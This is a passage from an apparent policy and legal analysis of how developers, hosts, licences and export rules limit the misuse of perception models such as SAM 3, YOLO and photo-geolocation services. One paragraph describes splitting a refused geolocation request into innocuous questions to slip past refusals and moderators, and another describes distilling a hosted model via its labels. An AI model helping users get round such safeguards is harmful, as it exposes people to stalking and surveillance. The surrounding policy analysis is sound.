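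Even a method that worked as designed would give detectors less protection than most models. Deng and colleagues' standard is that fine-tuning should be no easier than training from scratch. That is a real obstacle when training from scratch costs millions of dollars, but a small one for a YOLO11 model with 2.6 million weights, which a student can train on a single graphics card.

The adversary does not have to start from scratch either. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, starting from an ordinary pretrained model gave 22 points more accuracy than starting from random weights, and anyone who can find such a model has that advantage. The V2U drone reportedly runs a detector from 2020, and an integrator who means harm could likewise pick an older model that is not resistant.

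Resistance to fine-tuning may also hinder users the developer wants to help. The model card for *SAM 3* recommends fine-tuning for niche domains, and a safeguard that makes a model harder to adapt to aerial images in general would affect rescue teams too.

The case for resistance is stronger for a model that has no public equivalent, and for a task that few people have a good reason to perform, such as sorting faces by ethnicity. Resistance might then delay misuse until someone removes it or releases a comparable model without it. It would be a mistake to plan on more than a temporary delay.

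### What a host can do

When a provider hosts a model, the customer sends an image over the internet and gets back an answer. The customer never has the weights and cannot fine-tune them except on the provider's terms. (A sign-up form before a download, like the one for *SAM 3.1*, is a different thing, because the provider loses control as soon as the download finishes.)

Some technical safeguards work only when the model is hosted. Some services return features instead of labels so that customers can build their own classifiers. Cai and colleagues give the example of a face service that has deleted a person at that person's request, but whose features would still let a customer with a few photos train a classifier to recognise them. Their remedy shifts the deleted class's features until they look like those of other classes, after which new classifiers rarely recognise that class. The remedy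 assumes that the provider keeps the original network private, because anyone with the weights could compute the unshifted features.

A host can also check who is asking. In the access scheme that Wybitul proposes, ordinary requests need no verification. Requests in sensitive categories require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution, and an outside company does the checking. The provider publishes the requirements so that people can get credentials in advance. If a request clearly falls in a sensitive category, the system refuses unverified users and tells them which credential is missing. In doubtful cases it answers, but keeps a fuller log for later review. It answers verified users and logs those exchanges too.

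Wybitul wrote with biology and hacking in mind, and nobody has built the whole scheme. Wybitul accepts that it would reduce users' privacy somewhat and favour people who belong to institutions. Favouring them would be a considerable drawback for photo location, since many people who verify war footage are volunteers.

### Photo geolocation as a hosted service

Photo geolocation is the perception task where hosting matters most, because the best models are large and their owners run them as services. *PIGEON: Predicting Image Geolocations* (2023) describes a model that Haas, Skreta and colleagues at Stanford trained on Street View images. It put more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right place and beat one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street photos. Because of the risk to privacy, the team published the method but not the weights.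 This kept one good model away from stalkers but did not stop general assistants from learning the same skill, and today anyone with an account can ask one where a photo was taken.

Graylark Technologies, a Boston company, restricted its customers instead. 404 Media reported in January 2025 that the company was offering its GeoSpy tool to police while members of the public were also using it, and that some of them had asked for help finding particular women. The founder refused those requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted it. Vetting customers this way keeps out casual stalkers, but it doesn't restrain an officer who looks up a former partner unless the company or the police force reviews the searches.

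The large general assistants have mostly relied on refusals. When using OpenAI's o3 model to locate strangers' photos became popular in April 2025, TechCrunch found few safeguards against it. OpenAI replied that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information and not to identify private individuals in images, and that it monitored for abuse. Those rules mainly cover who is in a picture, and OpenAI's current models still answer ordinary questions about where a picture was taken, as their scores in Jiang and colleagues' comparison show.

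Refusing every request to locate a photo would be a poor rule, since most people who ask are curious about a holiday photo or checking a news story. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied limiting how precise the answer may be instead. They collected 1,000 conversations in which people tried to get GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, to locate a photo. For each turn, they marked how much the model had revealed, on a scale from country, city and neighbourhood to the name of the place and its exact coordinates. They then tested whether other models could moderate the conversations by flagging when the location revealed became more precise than a set limit.

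General models with suitable instructions caught disclosures of a country or city about as well as fine-tuned models did. The moderator seemed to need fine-tuning on labelled conversations to catch finer disclosures, such as the name of a restaurant, which are the ones a stalker could use to find someone.

Chen and colleagues' steering method adjusts the answer inside the model according to what the photo shows. A moderator works outside the model and applies limits that the provider can set differently for each customer. An anonymous user might get only the city, while a verified newsroom gets the street.

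Both controls have trouble with a user who never asks for the location. Wybitul describes how someone can split a suspicious request into a series of ordinary ones. For a photo, the user might ask what language the shop sign is in, which company uses that logo, and what kind of tram that is, then use the answers and a map to find the location. Each answer is harmless by itself and useful to somebody. Reviewing the whole conversation helps a host detect this, but the user could spread the questions over several services.

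### Providers that cut customers off

Hosting also lets a provider stop serving customers whose conduct it objects to while still serving others, which it could not do if it had released the weights. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. In 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. Organisations that search for trafficked and missing children could still use the service.

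The ban bound only Amazon. American police could still buy face searches from Clearview AI, and did.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The case involved audio, but a provider of hosted image analysis could also disable its services for a customer.

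Microsoft could have acted throughout but did so only after journalists published what their sources had told them. The company said it did not look at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage and which services the ministry used. Not looking at content protects other customers' privacy, but it also means a host may know little about what its largest customers are doing. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article.

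### What hosted control cannot reach

If a drone carries its model on board, a provider's rules can affect it only during development, for example if engineers use a hosted service to label footage. Armies can also run large models on their own computers, as can any company that doesn't want its searches logged.

Hosted access controls also cannot restrict models whose weights are already public, including general vision-language models. Mendes and colleagues found in 2024 that both open and proprietary models of this kind could locate photos. A stalker refused by every provider could use an open model, which would be less accurate than the best services but perhaps accurate enough.

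Customers can also use a hosted model to train a local one, because machine-made labels can replace human ones. An integrator could send in thousands of aerial images, save the bounding boxes the model returns, and train a small detector on the labeled images. Providers can forbid this in their terms and may notice the volume of requests in their logs, but the customer may already have enough labels by the time the provider closes the account.

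## Licence terms on open-weight perception models

A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer see who uses them or close anyone's account. It still has the licence, which sets the terms for copying and using the model. Many perception models have licences that allow use for any purpose, but some newer licences, including Meta's for *SAM 3*, forbid certain military uses.

### What a licence rests on

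A licence can rest on copyright, contract, or both. Copying a protected work without permission is unlawful, so a copyright owner can attach conditions to that permission. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Copyright covers a model's code, but it may not cover the weights. American copyright law protects only what a human author creates, and a training algorithm sets the weights. A developer could argue that the weights still have human authors because people chose the images, the network's design and the training settings. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) doesn't settle the question, since it grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which rights apply.

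If only contract law applies, Meta has to show that the user agreed. The licence treats anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model as having agreed to it. American courts readily enforce terms that a person clicked to accept, but are more sceptical of terms that merely came with a product. Someone who copied *SAM 3* from a colleague's hard drive may never have seen the terms.

Even if copyright covers weights, it is a poor way to enforce limits on what a model is used for. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a case about free software for model railways, a US appeals court held that a company could infringe copyright by copying code without the credits that the code's licence required. World of Warcraft's terms forbade players to let a program play for them. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), another US appeals court held that players who did so broke a contractual promise but did not infringe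 copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying.

The SAM License's ban on military use closely resembles the ban on automated play in World of Warcraft, which the Ninth Circuit considered in MDY v. Blizzard (2010). The court held that players who broke that ban breached their contract but did not infringe copyright. California law governs the SAM License, and federal courts in California follow the 2010 ruling, so military use would probably also be a breach of contract. It would become infringement only if the user went on copying the model after Meta had terminated the licence.

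Meta may terminate the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model. Meta could also sue for its losses, but it is unclear what money it loses when somebody misuses a model it gives away. Civil Software Licenses, a proposal for licences that allow only civilian use, argues that a defence contractor's breach would cause the software's creator substantial economic harm. That might be true of a small firm that also sells its software commercially. Meta would gain more from a court order stopping the misuse.

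Either way, Meta first has to learn of the breach. The licence states that Meta processes no information about how people use the model.

### Fine-tuned versions, gates and copies

Anyone who fine-tunes *SAM 3* owns their changes but may distribute the result only under Meta's terms and with a copy of the agreement. If an integrator adapts the model to aerial photos and gives it to a rescue team, the military clause binds the team too. The integrator also may not "permit others" to use the model for a forbidden purpose.

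The licence terms can fail to reach later users when the integrator passes on something other than the model. The licence lists documentation, code and weights among the materials it covers, but not outputs, and it does not define "derivative works". A small detector that an integrator trains on boxes drawn by *SAM 3* contains none of Meta's weights. Labelling the images is still a use of *SAM 3*, so the clause applies to an integrator who does it for a forbidden weapon. But a stranger who downloads the finished detector has no agreement with Meta.

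Meta also requires approval for downloads from its own page. Under the instructions that Carion and colleagues published with the code, users request access on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and download once Meta accepts them. A user called chen359 wrote in *Request to Review or Reset My Access Application* that Meta had rejected a request for *SAM 3.1*. The user promised not to use the model for surveillance, biometric identification or military purposes, although the licence does not mention surveillance or biometric identification. Another applicant, xiaoxinyue, a graduate student at a Beijing university, asked for a manual review. Meta can refuse applicants, but it cannot check what accepted applicants do later.

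Meta's access gate for *SAM 3* does not apply to redistributed copies. In September 2026 the German company Cubert posted an exact copy on Hugging Face without a gate, so that people using its software would not each need an account. Cubert's *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) includes the licence word for word and restates its main duties, including the military clause. The licence permits this copy because it lets anyone redistribute the model on the same terms. Anyone whom Meta has rejected can now download the same 3.45-gigabyte file from Cubert.

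Forbidding redistribution would not necessarily have helped. Meta gave the first version of its Llama language models only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week.

### Two readings of the military clause

Under the central clause of the SAM License, users must not be targets of trade controls (sanctions and export or import rules). They also may not use the model for activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on arms exports. The clause also bars "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes", as well as those related to nuclear industries, espionage, and guns or illegal weapons.

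The third part can be read broadly, as barring all military use, or narrowly, with "those" referring back to end uses that trade controls already prohibit. On the narrow reading, a military use breaches the licence only if a sanction or export rule forbids it.

The grammar favours the narrow reading, because "including" normally introduces examples of the thing just named. Meta had also written a plainer ban before, in its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses among activities that risk death or injury. That ban does not depend on trade controls. Under California law, if a contract's meaning stays uncertain, courts interpret it against the party that wrote it.

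However, trade controls do not prohibit the nuclear industry or gun-making in general, so these are odd examples of prohibited uses. Somebody at Meta may have condensed the Llama list. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), which contains the same clause, shows signs of hasty drafting. It provides that its section 9 survives termination, but it has only eight sections.

Courts seem more likely to accept the narrow reading, which could cover very little, depending on export law. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, notes that the main US export regulations do not apply to software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. *SAM 3* may not qualify for this exemption, because its licence restricts redistribution.

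| Who uses *SAM 3*, and for what | Forbidden on the broad reading? | Forbidden on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone maker under US sanctions, for anything | Yes | Yes |
| An American contractor, for a missile's guidance system | Yes | Yes, because ITAR covers the work |
| A Ukrainian workshop, for a strike drone with no American arms technology | Yes | Probably not |
| An allied army, for counting spare parts | Yes | Probably not |
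| A police force, for following protesters | Only if other law forbids it | Only if other law forbids it |

Oddly, the narrow reading is stricter on an American arms maker that obeys every export rule than on a foreign one those rules don't cover.

The licence does not prohibit police surveillance under either reading. It bars espionage and requires users to follow applicable privacy and data protection laws, but a police force that tracks people lawfully under its own country's rules does not breach it.

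The *BSD 3-Clause No Military License*, a software licence in the standard SPDX catalogue, is more plainly worded. It excludes the "design, construction, operation or maintenance of any military facility", but "facility" hardly covers a drone.

### Apache, YOLO and responsible-AI licences

In 2023 Meta released DINOv2, a network that turns images into general features on which other developers build detectors and classifiers. Its licence, the open-source Apache 2.0, lets anyone use the model for any purpose as long as they keep the required notices, and that permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025 under its own licence, which adds a clause restricting military use, lets Meta terminate the licence for breach, and requires anyone who distributes the model to display "Built with DINOv3".

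Meta can also change the DINOv3 terms. The new version must be "similar in spirit", takes effect immediately, and binds anyone who continues to use the model. SAM's terms shifted in the same way, from the Apache 2.0 licence Meta used for *SAM 2*. These changes don't affect the older models. An integrator who doesn't want to accept the clause can keep building on DINOv2 indefinitely, but gives up whatever DINOv3 does better.

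Ultralytics releases its YOLO models, the most popular detectors, under AGPL-3.0, which has strict terms on sharing source code but does not limit what the models are used for. Users who pass the models on may not add restrictions of their own, such as a ban on use in weapons. An arms company that sells a drone containing YOLO11 must offer the source code to the army that buys it, but not to the public. An army that builds the drone for itself does not have to offer the code to anyone. Companies that don't want to share their source code can buy a commercial licence from Ultralytics instead.

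If the V2U drone does run YOLOv5, its makers did not breach any restriction on use, because the open-source licence contains none. Joseph Redmon, who created the original YOLO, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. He had let anyone use the code for any purpose, so other developers continued developing it.

Responsible-AI licences try to combine open weights with a list of forbidden uses. The best known, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, was released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Anyone who passes the model on must include the list as an enforceable term in their own agreement. The licence's definition of a derivative includes models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. In principle, this covers models trained on machine-made labels, which the SAM License does not, but it would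 be difficult to prove where a detector's labels came from.

The list also comes closer to surveillance than Meta's clause does. It forbids producing information for immigration and asylum procedures or for law enforcement, such as a prediction that a person will commit a crime. The drafters had generated text and images in mind, and a lawyer could dispute whether a box around a pedestrian is such information. A perception licence could forbid using the model to follow or identify people without their consent. This would also forbid searching for a lost child who cannot consent, unless the licence made an exception.

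### Chinese military researchers and Llama

The best-documented breach of a use clause involves a language model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The team adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. In another paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

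Meta's terms forbade military use. A Meta policy director told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Pomfret and Pang note that it has limited ways to enforce its terms on public models. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes enforcement as a challenge (2025).

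The available remedies would probably achieve little. Meta could terminate the researchers' licence, which would oblige them to delete the files, but nobody outside their laboratories could check that they had. If Meta won a judgment in California against a Chinese military academy, it would find few assets to seize, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the judgment.

It is unclear how much the breach mattered. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not define performance, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do or whether anyone had put it into service. The team had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice president called a drop in the ocean. Meta also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own investment (Meyer, 2024, *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source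 AI*). This marginal-risk argument is probably a good one, but it is awkward for Meta because it implies that the ban in its own licence makes no difference either.

Three days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the drone maker Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was already fine-tuning the model to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meyer doubts that Meta was reacting to the story, since that many partnerships would take more than a few days to arrange.

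Meta reportedly made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objects that the exception seems to contravene Meta's own policy. The exception doesn't legally breach the policy, because a licensor can always permit more than its standard terms do. The objection is stronger ethically, because the Llama 3 policy lists military use among activities that risk death or bodily harm, and that risk doesn't depend on which army is using the model. In practice, the exception replaced the ban on military use with a requirement that armies get Meta's approval.

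This history also supports the narrow reading of the SAM clause, which Meta wrote a year after the first exception. Under that reading, the clause would ban only what trade controls prohibit, so most allied armies could use the model without asking permission.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon

Licence terms face a different test when the customer is the developer's own government. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for them allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which a perception model could be used for.

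Anthropic relied on its customer's promise almost as much as a developer of open weights does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the department used the model.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all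 federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two separate laws.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge added that the department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that the law covers the risk that a company may alter a product so that it stops working, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it trains the new versions that the department needs. Judge Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law was not meant for a contractor's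 "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

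The department evidently thought the clause would bind it, or it would not have fought so hard to remove it. Anthropic, the supplier, says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department also argued that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. After this, few suppliers will want to ask customers how they use a model, even when they have no other way to find out.

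With open weights, the department would have had less reason to fight. It could have kept using the files it had, and the majority's worry about a supplier altering the product would have applied only to later versions.

American law also denies copyright owners the most useful remedy, a court order to stop, when the federal government uses their work without permission. They can only claim money. The same rule protects contractors who act with the government's consent. Civil Software Licenses relies on the point that armies usually buy their weapons from companies, which may lack the armies' legal immunity. In the United States, those companies may be protected too.

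### What a licence does achieve

Licences influence companies that have lawyers and assets to lose. Meta announced an exception to Llama's terms for American defence contractors, which it would not have needed to do if they had been ignoring those terms. Venkat and Anjali left a YOLO detector out of their own release because of its licence. Some companies check licences automatically. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database for such checks, lists the SAM License as "Proprietary Free" rather than open source, which is often enough to make a cautious company stop and read it.

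This is a poor tradeoff between preventing misuse and allowing use. The clause did not stop the Chinese researchers, and it is most effective against contractors in countries where Meta could sue, which are mostly the countries whose armies Meta has since approved.

Licences also give hosting sites a reason to remove files. American law generally protects a site from liability for hosting material if it promptly removes that material after a copyright complaint, so sites tend to comply without first deciding whether copyright covers weights. In March 2023 Meta used such a complaint to get GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a tool for downloading the leaked Llama weights. Meta could do the same with Hugging Face if somebody posted a version of *SAM 3* fine-tuned for strikes by a sanctioned army. Removal would hide the model from casual users but would not affect copies already downloaded.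 Meta would also have no argument against Cubert's copy, which follows the terms.

Finally, a licence sets a norm that other people can cite. Because of its licence terms, Meta could call the Chinese army's use unauthorised on the day the story broke, and journalists and legislators could treat it as a breach. The applicant who promised Meta not to use *SAM 3.1* for surveillance apparently thought the licence ruled out more than it does. Developers who want that broader norm would have to write it into the licence. Adding a sentence on surveillance would do Meta little harm, since so few of *SAM 3*'s ordinary users track people for their work.

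## How export rules separate general models from controlled systems

A licence clause that relies on trade controls, as Meta's may, is only as strict as the export rules behind it. In the United States, the State and Commerce departments write most of those rules. The State Department licenses arms exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of products, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations.

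An item-based control requires a licence to export any product that matches a technical description, whoever the buyer is. An end-use or end-user control depends on what the buyer will do with the product or who the buyer is. For example, an exporter may not need a licence to ship a pump to a dairy, but may need one if they know that a missile factory ordered it.

The bureau's technical descriptions make up the Commerce Control List, and each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. A product that the regulations cover but no entry describes falls into the lowest category, EAR99. Exporters can usually ship EAR99 products without a licence, except to embargoed countries or for restricted buyers and uses. No entry describes a general object detector, so it is EAR99 at most.

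### "Specially designed"

Many entries cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for the listed purpose. The bureau defines that term in two steps, which export lawyers call catch and release.

The definition catches an item if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. It then releases a part, accessory or piece of software if any of these is true:

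- The government has already classified it in a lower category.
- It is a screw, washer, spring or similar piece of basic hardware.
- It does the same job, in an equivalent form, as something that manufacturers already produce for unlisted products.
- Its developer knew that it would go into unlisted products as well as listed ones.
- Its developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product in mind.
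- Its developer made it only for unlisted products.

"Unlisted" here includes products listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest kind of control. A developer that relies on what it knew or intended needs documents from the time of development to prove it, such as design notes or marketing plans.

Suppose an American company builds a guided missile and uses YOLO11 to find the target. The code that turns detections into steering commands exists only for the missile, so the definition catches it and nothing releases it. The definition also catches YOLO11, as software for use with a weapon, but releases it because Ultralytics wrote it for no particular product. A copy fine-tuned on the company's own missile footage would probably not be released. The State Department uses nearly the same definition for arms.

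This test is the closest export law comes to recognising a capability-neutral model. It depends on the developer's purpose, so a general detector keeps its classification even if a police force later uses it to follow dissidents.

### Software that anyone can download

A separate exclusion matters more for open-weight models. Software and technical knowledge fall outside the Commerce regulations once they are "published", meaning available to the public with no restriction on passing them on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts, but none for perception models.

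YOLO11 almost certainly qualifies for the exclusion for published software, since its open-source licence lets anyone redistribute it. *SAM 3* is less certain because of its licence terms. A company has to classify a private detector before exporting it, but not a better one that it has posted online. The exclusion also overrides the rules about buyers, so sending YOLO11 to a Russian drone maker would not breach the Commerce regulations, although financial sanctions might still forbid dealing with the company.

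*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the usual justification for excluding released models from the regulations, which is that nobody can contain a model's spread after its release. That reason applies only to models already released, but the exclusion also lets a developer escape the regulations by releasing a new one.

### The 2020 control on satellite-image software

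In January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control one kind of perception software while leaving general models alone. Its rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), created entry 0D521 on the ground that the software might give a significant military or intelligence advantage. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only exception was for the US government's own use. The law firm Akin Gump, in its client note *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), called this the first export control on dual-use items written explicitly for a kind of AI software.

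The entry covers geospatial imagery software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, the usual type of image network at the time, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. (A point cloud is a set of measured positions that maps a surface.) The software must also do all of the following:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and collecting positive and negative samples, which are image pieces with and without the object.
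2. Make the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on both kinds of sample to detect the object.
4. Find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

Standardising rotation means, for example, turning every sample of a parked aircraft so that the noses all point the same way. The network then only has to learn one view of the aircraft instead of hundreds.

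The entry covers only software that meets all of its criteria. The table shows how the entry applies to YOLO11 with its training code, to *SAM 3*, and to a hypothetical commercial product for labelling satellite images and training detectors on them.

| Requirement | YOLO11 and its training code | *SAM 3* | Satellite labelling-and-training product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially designed to train networks on geospatial imagery | No, it works on any images | No | Yes |
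| Interface for collecting samples | No | Partly, since a user can box an example | Yes |
| Standardised samples | No | No | Depends on the method |
| Trains a network on the samples | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Matches rotational patterns | Probably not | No | Depends on the method |
| Result | Outside | Outside | Inside only if it meets all four criteria |

YOLO11 does not meet the standardisation criterion because its training code usually varies images instead, flipping, resizing and recolouring them at random so that the network learns to handle different kinds of images. The maker of the satellite product could switch to this method, possibly without losing accuracy, and the entry would no longer cover the product.

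*SAM 3* lets users skip the work that the entry describes. In 2020 it was reasonable to assume that anyone looking for a new kind of object would have to collect samples and train a network. With *SAM 3*, they can type the object's name instead, though the results on aerial images are still poor.

Even the satellite product might fall outside the controls because of the term "specially designed". Its makers could argue that the labelling tool is general-purpose software if they built it for microscope slides as well as satellite photos and have the documents to show it. A rival with an identical tool could not make that argument if its business plan included only satellite customers.

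Akin Gump also found the wording unclear. The regulations do not define "geospatial", which might cover only images from satellites and aircraft, or also data from a car's laser scanner, a rooftop security camera or a phone video with location data. "Rotational pattern" might describe what most image-recognition software does. Akin Gump suggested that companies propose ways to separate software with real military value from ordinary commercial and open-source algorithms.

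The entry also covered only the software, not the knowledge needed to write it or the products that benefit from it. It therefore seems that an American company could have labelled the images and trained the detector at home, then exported the trained detector without a licence under this entry. The burden on the company's staff was heavier, because the rule on "deemed exports" counts showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A foreign engineer on a work visa might have needed a licence to receive code they had written.

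### How the 2020 control ran out

The entry belonged to a temporary series that the bureau uses for new technologies. An item stays in the series for a year, and the bureau can extend that by a year, up to twice, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant group of countries. Here that group was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. The requirement keeps the United States from restricting its own companies for years while foreign rivals sell the same products.

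The United States submitted its proposal in the first year, but Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control in January 2021, in its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Wassenaar's 2021 meetings were too limited to discuss the proposal properly, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control again. The software was then due to drop to EAR99 on January 6, 2023.

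A longer extension required the Under Secretary in charge of the bureau to publish a finding that it served national security or foreign policy. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked on June 25, 2026, still gives the 2023 date and lists no amendment after January 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* had the same text in January 2025. Under the regulation's terms, the software has almost certainly been EAR99 for nearly four years.

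The table still includes the entry, which may mislead a reader who does not check the date. It also still lists an epoxy that hides components from X-ray imaging, though the date for that entry passed in 2016.

Wassenaar appears never to have adopted the control. The pandemic explains the lack of agreement in the first two years but not in the third. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on military imaging software would have been hard to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

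### Face recognition and the police who buy it

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed combining a control-list entry with a rule about customers. The proposal, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), targeted face-recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning.

The proposed list entries were broader. The hardware entry covered "facial recognition systems" without mentioning crowds, and the software entry covered software specially designed to analyse and match voices, fingerprints or faces. But the software entry excluded software "solely for person or object detection", and both entries excluded products that check whether someone may open a phone or enter a building.

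This places the line between finding a person and identifying one, which is roughly where a perception model becomes a surveillance tool. A face-search engine needs a licence, but a general person detector does not. The software entry does not mention clothing or body shape, so a program that follows people from camera to camera by what they are wearing would apparently not have needed a licence either.

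Some products are hard to classify because they both control access and assist surveillance. National Law Review's *Footnote Frenzy* (2024) gives the example of an airport system that scans a traveller's face to display the right gate but stores the images in a database that police can search. A classification has to treat such a system as either access control or surveillance.

The rule about customers covered "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force. It applied in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and in countries under broader US embargoes or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. An exporter who knew that an item on the Commerce Control List was going to such a body would have needed a licence. Civilian rescue, fire and ambulance services were exempt, so this rule would not have cut off a Chinese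 mountain-rescue team from American equipment.

However, the proposed rule applied only to items on the list, and a general person detector is either EAR99 or published. The rule would have required a license to sell a listed camera to a repressive police force, but not to sell the detector running on it. It would also have restricted Americans who help certain named security bodies, which could have covered an engineer who installs the software. National Law Review's summary lists an exclusion from this restriction for activities related to published items.

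Before drafting the proposal, the bureau asked the public how to control surveillance technology. In 11 of the 22 comments, respondents preferred controls on uses and users to controls on listed items. They argued that surveillance products are often widespread and have many uses, so a list entry would either cover too much or go out of date. Carmakers, for example, were developing face recognition to unlock and start cars. Other commenters replied that some governments use the technology to track individuals and link their movements to biometric records.

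The argument against lists is convincing for detectors but weaker for searches of large face galleries, which have fewer ordinary uses and are easier to describe. The more serious weakness of rules about users is that an exporter has to know who the user is. Nvidia's statement that it cannot track its Jetson modules through resellers suggests that exporters often don't know.

The face-recognition proposal seems to have stalled after comments closed in September 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists a companion rule on military and intelligence users among those at the final stage, but not the face-recognition rule. The omission is weak evidence because the list gives only highlights. In November 2026 the bureau used section 744.24, which the companion proposal had reserved for intelligence users,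 for a new rule on data centres. The companion rule has therefore not taken effect as drafted, and nothing suggests that the face-recognition rule has.

### The European rule on covert surveillance

The European Union's dual-use regulation, binding since 2021, defines a cyber-surveillance item as one specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these items already need a licence because they are on the EU's control list.

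Article 5 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the control list. An exporter needs a licence if a national authority warns that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter who learns of such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

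Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its design, even if it can do other things. Unlike the American definition, the EU definition has no list of releases. Surveillance can be covert even in a public place if the people being watched could not reasonably expect it or do not know what happens to their data.

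Under the guidelines, face and emotion recognition do not automatically qualify, because they have other uses, but software that analyses stored video might. Cameras that film public spaces do not qualify, because they do not take data from information and telecommunication systems.

A general person detector would not meet the main-purpose test under these guidelines, but software sold to a security ministry for searching months of city footage could. Software that matches people by clothing could also meet it, because the EU definition does not depend on faces. The American proposal would not have covered such software.

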